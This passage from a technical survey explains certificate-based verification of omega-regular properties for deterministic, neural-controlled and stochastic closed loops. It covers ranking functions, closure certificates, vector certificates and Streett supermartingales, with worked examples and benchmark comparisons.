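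No trajectory from [0, 1] comes near 3, and the loop still satisfies GF a from its initial states. But the product has a transition from (3, q1) to itself, and q1 is accepting. If the decrease had to hold at every product state, B would have to satisfy B(3, q1) ≤ B(3, q1) − η, which is impossible, so a single unreachable state would rule out every proof of this kind.

In *Control Closure Certificates*, Murali, Oumer and Zamani (2025) describe the ideal rule, which requires the decrease only on the exact set of reachable states. In practice, an inductive invariant replaces that set. For a ranking function B, this invariant is the set where B ≥ 0. In the modified loop, B can keep its old values for x ≤ 1 and equal −1 for x > 1. The old checks still apply for x ≤ 1 because the successors of those states lie in [0, 0.5], and the conditions require nothing for x > 1.

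This certificate is discontinuous at x = 1, and every valid certificate for this loop must be discontinuous somewhere. The state (0.5, q1) is reachable, so B(0.5, q1) ≥ 0. The self-loop forces B(3, q1) < 0. If B(x, q1) were continuous in x, it would be zero at some x between 0.5 and 3. At that point, condition 2 would require the successor's value to be at least 0, while condition 4 would require it to be at most −η. Polynomials of any degree and ReLU networks are continuous, so neither can satisfy the conditions. The same argument, with p0 in place of q1, rules out a continuous Büchi ranking function on the direct route.

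The remedy is to use two functions, one that describes an invariant and another that decreases inside it. For the modified loop, the invariant 1 − x ≥ 0 and the ranking function V(x, q) = x are both linear, and together they prove GF a.

*Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (2025) uses the same separation for Markov decision processes, which are systems with random transitions and a choice of actions. It analyzes how the probability distribution over their states evolves. Its certificate is a pair (C, I), where C is a Büchi ranking function and I is an invariant. The paper proves that a process under a fixed strategy of a suitable kind satisfies its specification if and only if such a pair exists.

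The linear condition B(s′) ≥ λB(s) makes the search easier but is stricter still. For the modified loop, no single function satisfies it together with the other conditions, even if jumps are allowed. At (3, q1), B is negative and B ≥ λB, so λ ≥ 1. At (0.5, q1), however, B is nonnegative and must fall by η on the move to (0.25, q1) without going below λB(0.5, q1), so λ < 1.

### When a ranking function is certain to exist

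A proof rule is complete if every system that has the property also has a certificate. Chatterjee and colleagues prove completeness for Büchi ranking functions under these hypotheses:

- The system is a program with finitely many real variables, finitely many locations and finitely many transitions. Each transition has a guard and an update function.
- Every state has at least one successor. Adding transitions to a terminal location that loops forever ensures this.
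- The target is any set of states.

Under these hypotheses, every run visits the target infinitely often if and only if a Büchi ranking function exists. The theorem fixes η = 1 without loss of generality, because dividing B by η turns any certificate into one of this form. If φ has a DBA, applying the theorem to the product shows that the program satisfies φ exactly when the product has a Büchi ranking function. The update functions need not be polynomial, so the theorem also covers a neural closed loop, written as a program with one location and one update function f.

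The proof constructs the function by assigning 0 to reachable target states and −1 to unreachable states. It assigns every other reachable state the longest possible wait before the next target visit. These values satisfy the conditions by design, as long as the waits are finite. If the wait were infinite at some state, at least one of its finitely many successors would also have an infinite wait. Always moving to such a successor would produce a run that never reaches the target again, which contradicts the assumption.

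The finite number of successors is essential. Suppose one step from a non-target state could set a counter to any natural number, and the program then counted down to the target at zero. Every run would reach the target, but the first state would need a ranking value larger than every natural number. A deterministic closed loop avoids this problem because each product state has at most |Q| successors. A disturbance that can take any value in an interval does not meet the finiteness hypothesis.

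The theorem also guarantees only that some function exists, not that a polynomial or neural network will work. For the modified loop with the jam at x = 3, the constructed function is −1 on the unreachable states and necessarily jumps there.

The result is broader for violations. Chatterjee and colleagues define an existential version, in which B must be nonnegative at only one initial state and the ranking condition must hold for only one successor of each state. This version exists exactly when some run visits the target infinitely often. Given an NBA for ¬φ, a certificate therefore exists for every violation of any LTL formula φ.

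Verifying a formula φ that has no DBA is harder. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce it to refutation, but proving φ this way would require showing that no existential ranking function exists, which a failed search does not establish.

Co-Büchi ranking functions provide a positive certificate in such cases, but they are incomplete when the automaton is nondeterministic. For example, a program with two counters starts at (n, k) = (1, 1). It lowers k by 1 while k > 0 and moves to (n + 1, n + 1) when k = 0. The proposition a holds when k = 0. The program satisfies GF a, with gaps of length 1, 2, 3 and so on between the steps where a holds.

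In the product with the NBA for FG ¬a, a run can stay in q0 until the n-th gap and leave q0 on the first step of that gap. It then makes n accepting visits before it stops, and B must decrease by at least η at each one except the last. The initial value of B would therefore have to be at least (n − 1)η for every n, which is impossible for a real number. So no co-Büchi ranking function exists, even though the program satisfies the formula and every run makes finitely many accepting visits.

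The direct route handles the same program with B = k + 1 in p0, B = 0 in p1 and η = 1. Every step in p0 lowers B by exactly 1, and the growing gaps between accepting visits are not a problem because B may rise at those visits.

The negation route has no such gap when the automaton for ¬φ is deterministic. Only one run then starts from each product state, so the number of accepting visits remaining on that run is finite and can serve as B. This covers persistence properties such as FG a, whose negation GF ¬a has a DBA.

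### Searching for polynomial ranking functions

To find ranking functions automatically, Chatterjee and colleagues restrict both the program and the certificate to polynomials. Their algorithm gives each location of the product a polynomial of a chosen degree with unknown coefficients, then writes the ranking conditions as implications between polynomial inequalities. It also generates an invariant for each location, so the sign of the ranking polynomial does not have to identify the reachable states. The algorithm uses Putinar's Positivstellensatz, a theorem on positive polynomials, to turn the implications into quadratic equations and inequalities in the unknown coefficients, and passes these to a solver.

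The algorithm is sound, since every solution gives a valid ranking function. It is also semi-complete, meaning that if a polynomial ranking function exists, the search can succeed once the chosen degree is high enough. If the solver finds no solution, the algorithm returns "unknown", because a higher-degree or non-polynomial certificate may exist.

The experiments used 318 programs from two software-verification competitions, 287 of them linear and 31 not. For each program, the researchers tried to prove or refute four specifications about one variable x:

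- the program terminates and x never becomes negative;
- the program terminates or x leaves the range from −64 to 63;
- x ≥ 0 holds infinitely often;
- whenever x < −5, x > 0 holds eventually.

They compared their prototype with three existing tools and with a version that handed the original implications straight to the solver Z3. Adding up the results for the four specifications gives these numbers of cases settled within the 30-minute limit:

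| Tool | Linear programs (1,148 cases) | Non-linear programs (124 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and colleagues' prototype | 1,040 | 106 |
| Ultimate LTLAutomizer | 1,092 | does not support them |
| MuVal | 1,000 | 89 |
| nuXmv | about 850 | 59 |
| Z3 on the original implications | 388 | 0 |

The figure for nuXmv is approximate because the published counts for one specification do not add up.

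Ultimate LTLAutomizer, a mature tool with heuristics for linear programs, settled more linear cases than the prototype, but the prototype settled 10 that no other tool could. On non-linear programs, the prototype settled the most cases, including 11 that no other tool did. The Z3 row suggests that the conversion to quadratic constraints makes the method practical, since without it the solver settled about a third of the linear cases and none of the non-linear ones.

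The recurrence specification, GF (x ≥ 0), is the closest to the charger example. On linear programs, the prototype proved it 87 times and refuted it 187 times, compared with 86 proofs and 194 refutations for Ultimate LTLAutomizer. On non-linear programs, the prototype proved it 20 times and refuted it 6 times, while nuXmv proved it 17 times and refuted it 9 times. The prototype's proofs on linear programs took 5.4 seconds on average, the same as Ultimate LTLAutomizer's, but its refutations took 81.5 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for Ultimate LTLAutomizer.

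All four specifications have a DBA, so the experiments do not test proofs of persistence on all runs. None of the programs contains a neural network. In principle, the same algorithm could handle a ReLU controller written as a program with one linear branch for each combination of active and inactive neurons. But 20 neurons allow up to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and each branch would add its own constraints.

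## Closure certificates over pairs of states

A co-Büchi ranking function gives each product state one number, which must be large enough to bound the remaining accepting visits on every run from that state. The two-counter program in the previous section has no such function, because runs from its initial state can make any finite number of accepting visits. A closure certificate instead gives a number to each pair of an earlier and a later state.

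### Transition invariants

The idea behind closure certificates comes from program verification, where Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko introduced transition invariants in 2004. The transitive closure of a system's step relation contains the pair (s, t) if the system can get from s to t in one or more steps. Murali and colleagues describe a transition invariant as any set that contains all such pairs of reachable states. This extends the ordinary invariant, which overestimates the set of states the system can reach, to an overestimate of where the system can go from each of them.

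A relation is well-founded if there is no infinite sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which every pair (sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) belongs to the relation. It is disjunctively well-founded if it is a union of finitely many well-founded relations. Podelski and Rybalchenko showed that if a transition invariant, restricted to pairs of accepting states, is disjunctively well-founded, then no run visits accepting states infinitely often. A proof of this kind can therefore use different decreasing quantities for different pairs.

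The same freedom would be unsound if applied to single steps. Suppose a program with two natural-number counters alternates forever between (m, n) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every step lowers m or n, and the relations "m fell" and "n fell" are both well-founded, yet the program never stops. The transitive closure contains the pair from (1, 0) back to (1, 0), in which neither counter fell, so the two relations do not cover the closure.

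Now suppose each step either lowers n and leaves m unchanged, or lowers m and sets n to any natural number. After one or more steps, either m has fallen, or m is unchanged and n has fallen. The two relations now cover the whole transitive closure, so the program must stop.

The general proof uses Ramsey's theorem. Suppose a run visits accepting states infinitely often, at y₀, y₁, y₂, …, and well-founded relations R₁, …, R_k cover all pairs of accepting states in the transition invariant. For i < j, the system can get from yᵢ to yⱼ, so some Rₘ contains the pair (yᵢ, yⱼ). Label the pair with one such m. Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite subset of the visits in which all pairs have the same label c. In order, these visits form an infinite sequence in R_c, which contradicts well-foundedness.

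The version of Ramsey's theorem needed here has a short proof. Infinitely many visits follow the first one, and there are only k possible labels, so the first visit has the same label with infinitely many of them. We keep those and discard the others, then repeat the step with the next remaining visit, and so on. Each visit chosen this way has the same label with all later chosen visits. Since there are only k labels, this label is the same for infinitely many of the chosen visits, and those visits form the required subset.

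The visits in this subset may be far apart in the run, so the argument needs a label for every pair, including the non-consecutive pairs that a covering of single steps leaves unlabelled.

### From relations to functions

Murali and colleagues represent a transition invariant by a real-valued function T of two states, which is nonnegative on every pair in the invariant. A recent survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), accordingly describes closure certificates as functional transition invariants. For safety, the conditions are:

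1. T(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. If T(f(x), y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0, for all states x and y.
3. T(x₀, u) ≤ −η for every initial state x₀ and unsafe state u, where η > 0 is fixed.

Condition 1 is the base case and covers paths of one step. Condition 2 is the inductive step, which adds one step to the front of a path. Together they make T nonnegative on every pair of states where the loop can get from the first to the second, so by condition 3 no initial state leads to an unsafe one. The argument does not cover the starting moment, so one must check separately that no initial state is unsafe.

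Murali and colleagues prove that every barrier certificate yields a closure certificate, and that a closure certificate can be much simpler. In their example, every state moves to 0, the initial states are 1, 3, 5, … and the unsafe states are 2, 4, 6, …, up to a limit that depends on a chosen degree d. A barrier certificate has to change sign between each pair of consecutive integers from 1 up to the limit. That takes more than d sign changes, so no polynomial of degree d can be a barrier certificate. But the linear function T(x, y) = −y is a closure certificate, because T does not have to separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. B(x) = x would also work as a barrier certificate if the barrier argument began after the first step, when the state is 0.

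Their first case study, a one-dimensional Kuramoto oscillator (a standard model of synchronising rhythms), is weaker evidence for the claim. They found the closure certificate T(x, y) = 10 − 4.094y in about 10 minutes and report that the linear program for a linear barrier certificate had no solution. However, B(x) = x − 2.3 is a linear barrier certificate for the map they print, because the initial states lie below 1.75, the unsafe states lie above 2.44, and no successor exceeds 2.2. Their linear program probably used a stricter linear version of the barrier condition.

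For persistence and LTL, a condition on decrease replaces condition 3. On the product with an NBA for ¬φ, the conditions become:

1. T(s, s′) ≥ 0 for every product state s and every successor s′.
2. If T(s′, t) ≥ 0 for a successor s′ of s, then T(s, t) ≥ 0.
3. If T(s₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, y′) ≥ 0, where s₀ is initial and y and y′ are accepting, then T(s₀, y′) ≤ T(s₀, y) − η.

The persistence version has the same form, but it uses states of the loop instead of product states and replaces the accepting states with the region that the loop should eventually leave.

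### Soundness and boundedness

For any product run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, we first show that T(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≥ 0 whenever i < j. Condition 1 gives the case i = j − 1. If the inequality holds for sᵢ₊₁ and sⱼ, condition 2 gives it for sᵢ and sⱼ, so by induction it holds for every i < j.

Let y₀, y₁, y₂, … be the accepting states that the run visits after time 0. Then T(s₀, yᵢ) ≥ 0 and T(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) ≥ 0, so condition 3 applies to each visit and the next. After i applications,

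0 ≤ T(s₀, yᵢ) ≤ T(s₀, y₀) − iη,

and so i ≤ T(s₀, y₀)/η. The run makes only finitely many accepting visits, and the closed loop satisfies φ.

Murali and colleagues also require T to be bounded. Their proof uses an upper bound T* on all values of T, although the finite value T(s₀, y₀) would suffice. Boundedness gives the same limit for every run, at most T*/η + 1 accepting visits after time 0. Polynomials and ReLU networks are automatically bounded on a compact state space.

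In general, though, it excludes valid proofs. In the two-counter program, k falls to 0, after which (n, k) becomes (n + 1, n + 1), and a holds when k = 0. With η = 1, define T on its product with the NBA for FG ¬a as follows:

| From | To (n, k, q0) | To (n, k, q1) |
|---|---|---|
| (m, l, q0) | 0 | k |
| (m, l, q1) | −1 | 0 if m = n and k < l, otherwise −1 |

All three conditions hold because, while a run is in the accepting state q1, it stays between two consecutive occurrences of a, where k falls by 1 at every step. But T is unbounded, and no bounded certificate can exist because, for every n, the program has a run with n accepting visits. Oumer and colleagues don't require boundedness in their definition, so it admits this certificate.

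T(s₀, y₀) depends on the first accepting state as well as the initial state, unlike a ranking function's value at the initial state. The length of the gap is known by the time a run reaches that accepting state.

### The halving loop with pairs

In the product of the halving loop x' = 0.5x with the NBA for FG ¬a, a run can move from q0 to q1, or stay in q1, only when x ≥ 0.1. Take η = 0.05 and this T:

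| From | To (y, q0) | To (y, q1) |
|---|---|---|
| (x, q0) | 1 | y |
| (x, q1) with x ≥ 0.1 | −1 | 0.5x − y |
| (x, q1) with x < 0.1 | −1 | −1 |

For condition 1, the moves out of q0 have values 1 and x/2, both nonnegative. A move within q1 goes from x to y = x/2 and has value 0.5x − x/2 = 0.

Condition 2 holds whenever s is in q0, because every value in that row is nonnegative. If s = (x, q1) has a successor, then x ≥ 0.1 and the successor is (x/2, q1). For a target in q0, T(s′, t) is −1, so the condition holds vacuously. For a target (y, q1), T(s′, t) ≥ 0 implies that x/2 ≥ 0.1 and y ≤ x/4, so 0.5x − y ≥ x/4 > 0.

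In condition 3, T(s₀, (y, q1)) is y, which is never negative. The inequality T((y, q1), (y′, q1)) ≥ 0 means that y ≥ 0.1 and y′ ≤ y/2. The value therefore falls by at least y/2, and since y/2 ≥ 0.05, it falls by at least η.

The certificate allows at most 11 accepting visits, the same bound the ranking function gave. The transition invariant is loose because, from (x, q1) with x ≥ 0.1, it allows every y up to x/2, whereas the loop reaches only x/2, x/4 and so on.

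Automatic searches often replace condition 2 with the stricter linear inequality T(s, t) ≥ λT(s′, t) for a fixed λ ≥ 0. No such λ works for the table. T is 0 from (1, q0) to (0, q1) but 0.25 from the successor (0.5, q1) to the same state, so λ would have to be 0. T would then have to be nonnegative everywhere, but it is −1 from (1, q1) to q0. Replacing the entry y with y + 0.25 gives a certificate that satisfies the inequality with λ = 1.

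### What pairs add and what they cost

Every co-Büchi ranking function B yields a closure certificate. If B(s) < 0, set T(s, t) = 0 for every t. If B(s) ≥ 0, set T(s, t) = B(t) when 0 ≤ B(t) ≤ B(s), or when 0 ≤ B(t) ≤ B(s) − η if s is accepting, and set T(s, t) = −1 otherwise. Condition 1 restates the ranking conditions, condition 2 holds because B never rises along reachable moves, and condition 3 holds because B falls by η at each accepting visit. The two-counter program shows that the converse is false, at least if T may be unbounded. Murali and colleagues prove that a closure certificate also exists whenever the older method of blocking automaton moves with barriers succeeds.

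These results concern arbitrary functions. With a fixed template, the extra variables increase the number of coefficients. For six state variables and two automaton states, a quadratic closure certificate has a function of 12 variables for each of the four pairs of automaton states, which makes 4 × 91 = 364 coefficients. A quadratic ranking function has 56. Condition 3 is harder still because it involves three states at once, or 18 variables.

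One advantage of condition 3 for neural controllers is that it does not contain f. The network appears only in conditions 1 and 2, whereas a ranking function's decrease condition contains f.

Murali and colleagues' other two experiments each took more than an hour, although both systems have only two state variables. They expressed a safety property of two coupled oscillators in LTL and took 1 hour and 50 minutes to check it on the product. The other system was two connected rooms that start between 21 and 24 degrees, with heating controlled by a simple linear rule. Proving that this system spends only finitely many steps with either room at 26 degrees or below took about 1.5 hours.

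### Several functions instead of one

If no certificate of a given degree exists, one can raise the degree or use several functions together. Oumer and colleagues do the latter with a vector certificate T, which consists of k functions T₁, …, T_k. Condition 1 must hold for each function. Condition 2 becomes T(s, t) ≥ A·T(s′, t) in every component, where A is a k × k matrix of nonnegative numbers, so the induction step for each function can use the values of all k functions at (s′, t). The state t counts as possibly reachable from s only if all k functions are nonnegative at (s, t).

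Their smallest example has one state variable, which starts at 0 and moves to 2 and then to 4. The unsafe states are 1 and 3. Any closure certificate T must make T(0, y) negative at y = 1, nonnegative at 2, negative at 3 and nonnegative at 4. A quadratic in y cannot change sign three times, so no quadratic closure certificate exists.

Oumer and colleagues report a quadratic certificate with two components. With the rounded coefficients they print, the second component is about 0.002 at (0, 3), where the proof requires at most −0.001. An alternative certificate that is easy to check by hand is T₁(x, y) = y − 1.5 and T₂(x, y) = (y − 2)(y − 4). Both are nonnegative at y = 2 and y = 4, T₁ is negative at y = 1, and T₂ is negative at y = 3. Since neither depends on x, condition 2 holds with A as the identity matrix.

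For persistence and LTL, condition 3 requires only that at least one component fall by η between two accepting visits, and different pairs of visits may use different components. This is the piecewise argument of Podelski and Rybalchenko. Oumer and colleagues cite Ramsey's theorem in their proof but fix the decreasing component in advance, which leaves a gap. We can close it by labeling each pair of visits (yᵢ, yⱼ) with a component that falls between them. Ramsey's theorem then gives an infinite set of visits in which every pair has the same label c. Along these visits T_c(s₀, ·) falls by at least η each time, which is impossible because it can never be negative.

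If no component exceeds M, a simpler argument also gives an explicit bound on the number of accepting visits. We can divide the possible values of (T₁, …, T_k) into boxes with side η. Two accepting visits in the same box would differ by less than η in every component, which condition 3 forbids, so the run makes at most about (M/η + 1)ᵏ accepting visits.

Oumer and colleagues also define vector co-Büchi ranking functions, which have components B₁, …, B_k over single states, again linked by a matrix in the invariant. Every component must fall by η at every accepting visit, because a piecewise argument over single steps would be unsound. This condition is stronger than soundness requires, since it is enough for one fixed component to fall while the others only describe the invariant.

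The difference matters for the modified charger loop of the previous section, which starts in [0, 1], halves x when x is at most 1, and follows x' = 1.25x − 0.75 when x is between 1 and 3. This loop has no continuous co-Büchi ranking function. Continuous vector versions fail for the same reason, since some component must be zero at the edge of the invariant.

A vector closure certificate with two continuous components does exist. Let T₁ = x − y for every pair of automaton states, and define T₂ by this table, where g(x) is f(x) for x ≥ 0.1 and x − 0.05 below that:

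| From | To (y, q0) | To (y, q1) |
|---|---|---|
| (x, q0) | 1 | y + 3 |
| (x, q1) | −1 | g(x) − y |

Since f never raises x, T₁ is nonnegative along every run, and when the run starts from an initial state, this rules out y > 1. For y ≤ 1, g(y) is at most y − 0.05, so T₂ falls by at least 0.05 between visits to accepting states. Conditions 1 and 2 hold with A as the identity matrix. Every entry of the certificate is continuous and piecewise linear, so ReLU networks can represent it exactly.

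### The case studies with vector certificates

Oumer and colleagues compared polynomial certificates on four systems. They considered safety for two systems with two variables each, one that rotates its state by a quarter turn at each step and the Van der Pol oscillator. They considered a persistence property for three coupled Kuramoto oscillators and the LTL property F¬a ∧ F¬b ∧ FG¬c for a four-variable predator-prey model.

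| System | Certificate | Functions | Degree | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Barrier | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| | Closure | 1 | 5 | 48 |
| | Vector closure | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Van der Pol | Barrier | 1 | 5 | 69 |
| | Closure | 1 | 5 | 1,263 |
| | Vector closure | 3 | 4 | 119 |
| Kuramoto | Vector co-Büchi ranking | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| | Closure | 1 | none found up to 4 | – |
| | Vector closure | 2 | 3 | 391 |
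| Predator-prey | Vector co-Büchi ranking | 2 | 5 | 210 |
| | Closure | 1 | none found up to 4 | – |
| | Vector closure | 3 | 3 | 3,003 |

Splitting a closure certificate into several functions lowered the degree on both safety problems and made the search about ten times faster on the Van der Pol oscillator. An ordinary barrier certificate was even faster on the oscillator. On the other two systems, vector co-Büchi ranking functions took about an eighth and a fourteenth as long as vector closure certificates. These results suggest trying functions of single states first, then functions of pairs if that fails. The comparison includes no co-Büchi ranking function with a single component, so it does not show how much the extra components helped.

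The "none found" entries are weaker evidence than the impossibility proof for the system on a line. The search stopped at degree 4 because higher-degree problems were too large to run, and it used sum-of-squares programming, which can miss polynomials that satisfy the conditions. The researchers also had to choose the matrix A by experiment. For the Kuramoto model they replaced sin z with z − z³/6, so those certificates apply to the polynomial approximation, not to the oscillators themselves.

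### Closed loops with neural controllers

None of these systems has a neural-network controller. The definitions allow one, since f can be any function, but the polynomial search does not, because a ReLU network is not a polynomial. Nadali and colleagues use a neural network as the certificate T, not as the controller, and train it from data.

In *Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) apply closure certificates directly to loops with neural controllers. Their method covers LTL and omega-regular properties in general, and they report that a prototype works on several popular benchmarks. A later tutorial by three of the five researchers, *Formal Verification of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Zhi, Wang and Zhang, 2026), concentrates on barrier certificates for safety and on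 reward martingales, which describe how disturbances to the state affect the total reward a controller collects.

Wang and colleagues also consider controllers in noisy environments, where the same starting state can lead to different trajectories. They use closure certificates to prove that the property holds with probability 1 in this setting, and they outline an extension to quantitative verification.

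## Stochastic closed loops

Wind, sensor errors and uneven ground make the next state of a real system partly random. We model this as x' = f(x, w), where the disturbance w has the same distribution at every step and does not depend on earlier disturbances. One starting state can lead to many trajectories, so we ask for the probability that a trajectory satisfies the specification.

In a stochastic version of the charger example, x is still in [0, 1] and the one-neuron controller is the same, but someone occasionally pushes the robot away from its charger. The loop becomes x' = 0.5x + w, where w is 0.5 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The specification is still GF a, where a means x < 0.1.

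If a push comes at every step from x = 1, the robot stays at 1 forever and violates GF a. This trajectory has probability zero, because n pushes in a row have probability 1/20ⁿ. Four steps in a row without a push bring the robot from anywhere in [0, 1] to within 0.0625 of the charger, and such runs occur infinitely often with probability 1. GF a therefore holds with probability 1, or almost surely. No certificate that covers every possible disturbance, as in the earlier sections, can exist for this loop, because it would also prove GF a for the trajectory that stays at 1.

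A noisy loop can satisfy a property almost surely, meaning with probability 1, or quantitatively, meaning with probability at least a given p, such as 0.999. Over an infinite run, a loop that has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at every step eventually crashes with probability 1. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 arises when the risk fades over time, for example because the system drifts away from the danger.

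### Why the automaton cannot guess

For a deterministic loop, verification by negating the specification works with any nondeterministic Büchi automaton (NBA). With noise, this method can give a wrong answer, because choosing an accepting run may require knowing future random events.

Suppose the trace is a sequence of fair coin tosses, and an NBA has two states, h and t, both initial and accepting. State h has moves only on heads and state t only on tails, and every move can lead to either state, so each choice of state is a guess about the next toss. Every trace has an accepting run, the one whose guesses are all correct. But if a rule chooses the states using only past tosses, each guess is correct with probability 1/2. The resulting run continues through n tosses with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it eventually gets stuck with probability 1.

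If this NBA represents φ, the product under any such rule gives probability 0 to a property that every trace satisfies. This result is too pessimistic but safe. If the NBA represents ¬φ, the same error can make a controller that violates φ appear correct. For example, we can add a non-accepting sink for wrong guesses and assign the value 3 to product states with a correct guess, 1 to those with a wrong guess and 0 to the sink. After a correct guess, the next value is 3 or 1 with equal probability, so the value falls from 3 to 2 on average. After a wrong guess, it falls from 1 to 0. These inequalities hold for every automaton move and seem to prove that accepting visits stop with probability 1. But every trace has a run that visits accepting states infinitely often, so every trace violates φ.

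In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) use deterministic Streett automata to avoid the problem. The state of a deterministic automaton depends only on the labels it has read so far. The automaton's product with the loop is therefore a Markov chain, a random process in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state.

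A Streett condition is a list of pairs (A, B) of state sets, and a run is accepting if, for every pair, it visits A finitely often or B infinitely often. Every omega-regular property has a deterministic automaton with a Streett condition. For GF a, a two-state automaton that records whether it has just read a needs one pair, with all states as A and "just read a" as B. For FG a, which no DBA recognises, the same automaton works with "did not just read a" as A and the empty set as B. For GF a ∧ FG b, where neither the formula nor its negation has a DBA, a four-state automaton tracks both propositions and uses one pair for each conjunct.

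Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, keep the Büchi condition and restrict the automaton's nondeterminism instead. They use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), which can choose between moves only before it enters the part that contains its accepting states. Adding a rejecting sink for the missing moves turns the two-state NBA for FG a into an LDBA, whose only choice is when to move to its accepting state. A resolver is a rule that makes such choices based on the current states of the loop and the automaton.

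Henzinger and colleagues prove that, under any resolver, the probability of infinitely many accepting visits (the acceptance probability) is at most the probability that the loop satisfies φ. Any lower bound on the acceptance probability is therefore also a lower bound on the probability of satisfying φ. This bound may be loose because of the resolver. For FG a, the acceptance probability is 0 if the resolver never commits to a point after which a always holds, even if the loop always satisfies FG a. The choice of automaton can also make the bound loose. If an LDBA guesses one future coin toss and accepts everything after a correct guess, the acceptance probability is 1/2 even when every trace satisfies the property.

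### Streett supermartingales

A Streett supermartingale proves that a Markov chain satisfies one Streett pair (A, B) almost surely. It consists of an invariant I, a function V from I to the nonnegative real numbers, and positive constants ε and M. The invariant contains the initial states, and the process stays inside it with probability 1. At each state s in I, the expected value of V after one step has to obey a bound:

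| Location of s | Upper bound on the expected next value |
|---|---|
| in A but not in B | V(s) − ε |
| in B | V(s) + M |
| in neither | V(s) |

When B is empty, these are the conditions of a co-Büchi ranking function, except that they apply to the average over the noise. When A contains every state, they similarly resemble the conditions of a Büchi ranking function. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, write all three conditions as one inequality and note that older certificates for recurrence are the special case in which A is the complement of B.

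When V only has to fall on average, it may rise on some runs as long as it falls enough on others. V(s)/ε then limits the expected number of visits to A before the process reaches B, but no longer limits the number on every run.

The soundness proof uses Robbins and Siegmund's convergence theorem for three sequences of nonnegative random variables, Vₜ, Uₜ and Wₜ, all known at time t. If the expected value of Vₜ₊₁, given everything up to time t, is at most Vₜ − Uₜ + Wₜ, then with probability 1 either the sum of all Uₜ is finite or the sum of all Wₜ is infinite.

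To apply the theorem, let Vₜ be the value of V at time t. Let Uₜ be ε when the state is in A but not in B, and 0 otherwise. Let Wₜ be M when the state is in B, and 0 otherwise. If a run visits B only finitely often, the sum of the Wₜ is finite, so with probability 1 the sum of the Uₜ is also finite. The run then visits A outside B only finitely often, and therefore visits A only finitely often, as the pair requires.

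We can think of Vₜ as a bank balance with withdrawals Uₜ and deposits Wₜ. For a fixed number c, we stop the process just before total deposits exceed c. The balance plus all past withdrawals minus all past deposits is then a supermartingale that never falls below −c, so it converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Total withdrawals are therefore finite on runs that never stop, except on a set of runs with probability 0. Every run with finite total deposits has a total below some whole number c. Since there are countably many whole numbers, the runs with finite total deposits but infinite total withdrawals have probability 0.

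Abate, Giacobbe and Roy require one function for each pair in a list. The functions need not be related, because finitely many events that each have probability 1 also occur together with probability 1. This fails for smaller probabilities, since two events that each have probability 0.9 may occur together with probability only 0.8.

Their first example shows why a pair can be easier to prove than its parts. A process on the integers starts at 0 and, with equal probability, either counts upwards through the positive numbers or downwards through the odd negative numbers. The specification is GF (x is even) ∨ FG (x < 0). Each half holds with probability 1/2, so no certificate can prove that either half holds almost surely, but every run satisfies one of them. If A is the set x ≥ 0 and B is the set of even numbers, the function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even numbers is a Streett supermartingale.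 It falls by 1 at positive odd numbers, rises by 1 at the even numbers that the process visits, and stays at 1 on the negative branch.

### The charger with random pushes

For the noisy charger, we again use the two-state DBA for GF a, in which p1 is accepting and p0 is not. In the Streett pair, A contains all product states and B contains those with p1. We take V(x, p0) = x + 0.025, V(x, p1) = 0, ε = 0.025 and M = 0.55. A push of 0.5 occurs with probability 0.05, so w has mean 0.025 and the expected next position is 0.5x + 0.025.

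| From | When | V before | Expected V after | Required | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, p0) | x ≥ 0.1 | x + 0.025 | 0.5x + 0.05 | fall of at least 0.025 | the fall is 0.5x − 0.025 |
| (x, p0) | x < 0.1 | x + 0.025 | 0 | fall of at least 0.025 | the fall is x + 0.025 |
| (x, p1) | x ≥ 0.1 | 0 | 0.5x + 0.05 | rise of at most 0.55 | x is at most 1 |
| (x, p1) | x < 0.1 | 0 | 0 | rise of at most 0.55 | the value does not change |

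A single step can still raise V outside B. If a push comes at x = 0.1 in state p0, the robot moves to 0.55 and V rises from 0.125 to 0.575. On average, the decreases in V during the 95% of steps without a push outweigh such increases.

V is at most 1.025, so the expected time to reach p1 is at most 1.025/0.025 = 41 steps. The true expectation is below 5.6 steps, because the expected wait for four consecutive steps without a push is about 4.6 steps and the automaton needs one more step to react.

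If pushes came with probability 0.1 instead, V would no longer fall at x = 0.1, because halving would bring the robot 0.05 closer and pushes would move it 0.05 away on average. The property would still hold almost surely, but proving it would require a different function.

### Finding Streett supermartingales

To automate the search, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy fix templates for V and the invariant, and optionally for the controller. They need a closed formula for the expected next value of V. If this formula and the templates are piecewise polynomial, the search is a decidable problem in real arithmetic, but practical only for small cases. If everything is piecewise linear, Farkas' lemma makes the search easier by replacing a statement about all states with the existence of suitable multipliers, which a solver can look for together with the template coefficients. If the invariant is also known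 and the controller is fixed, the search is a linear program.

Their prototype solved all 11 benchmarks reported, in 0.09 to 28.93 seconds each. The benchmarks include random walks and models of room temperature, and in six of them the solver also found the controller's parameters. One specification required the temperature to stay safe and, if it became cold infinitely often, to become hot infinitely often. Finding the certificate, the invariant and the controller together took 28.58 seconds. This fell to 4.64 seconds when the researchers supplied the invariant and fixed the controller's output at high temperatures.

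None of the controllers was a neural network. The temperature controllers were linear functions αx + β, and another benchmark used a switching rule with one bit of memory.

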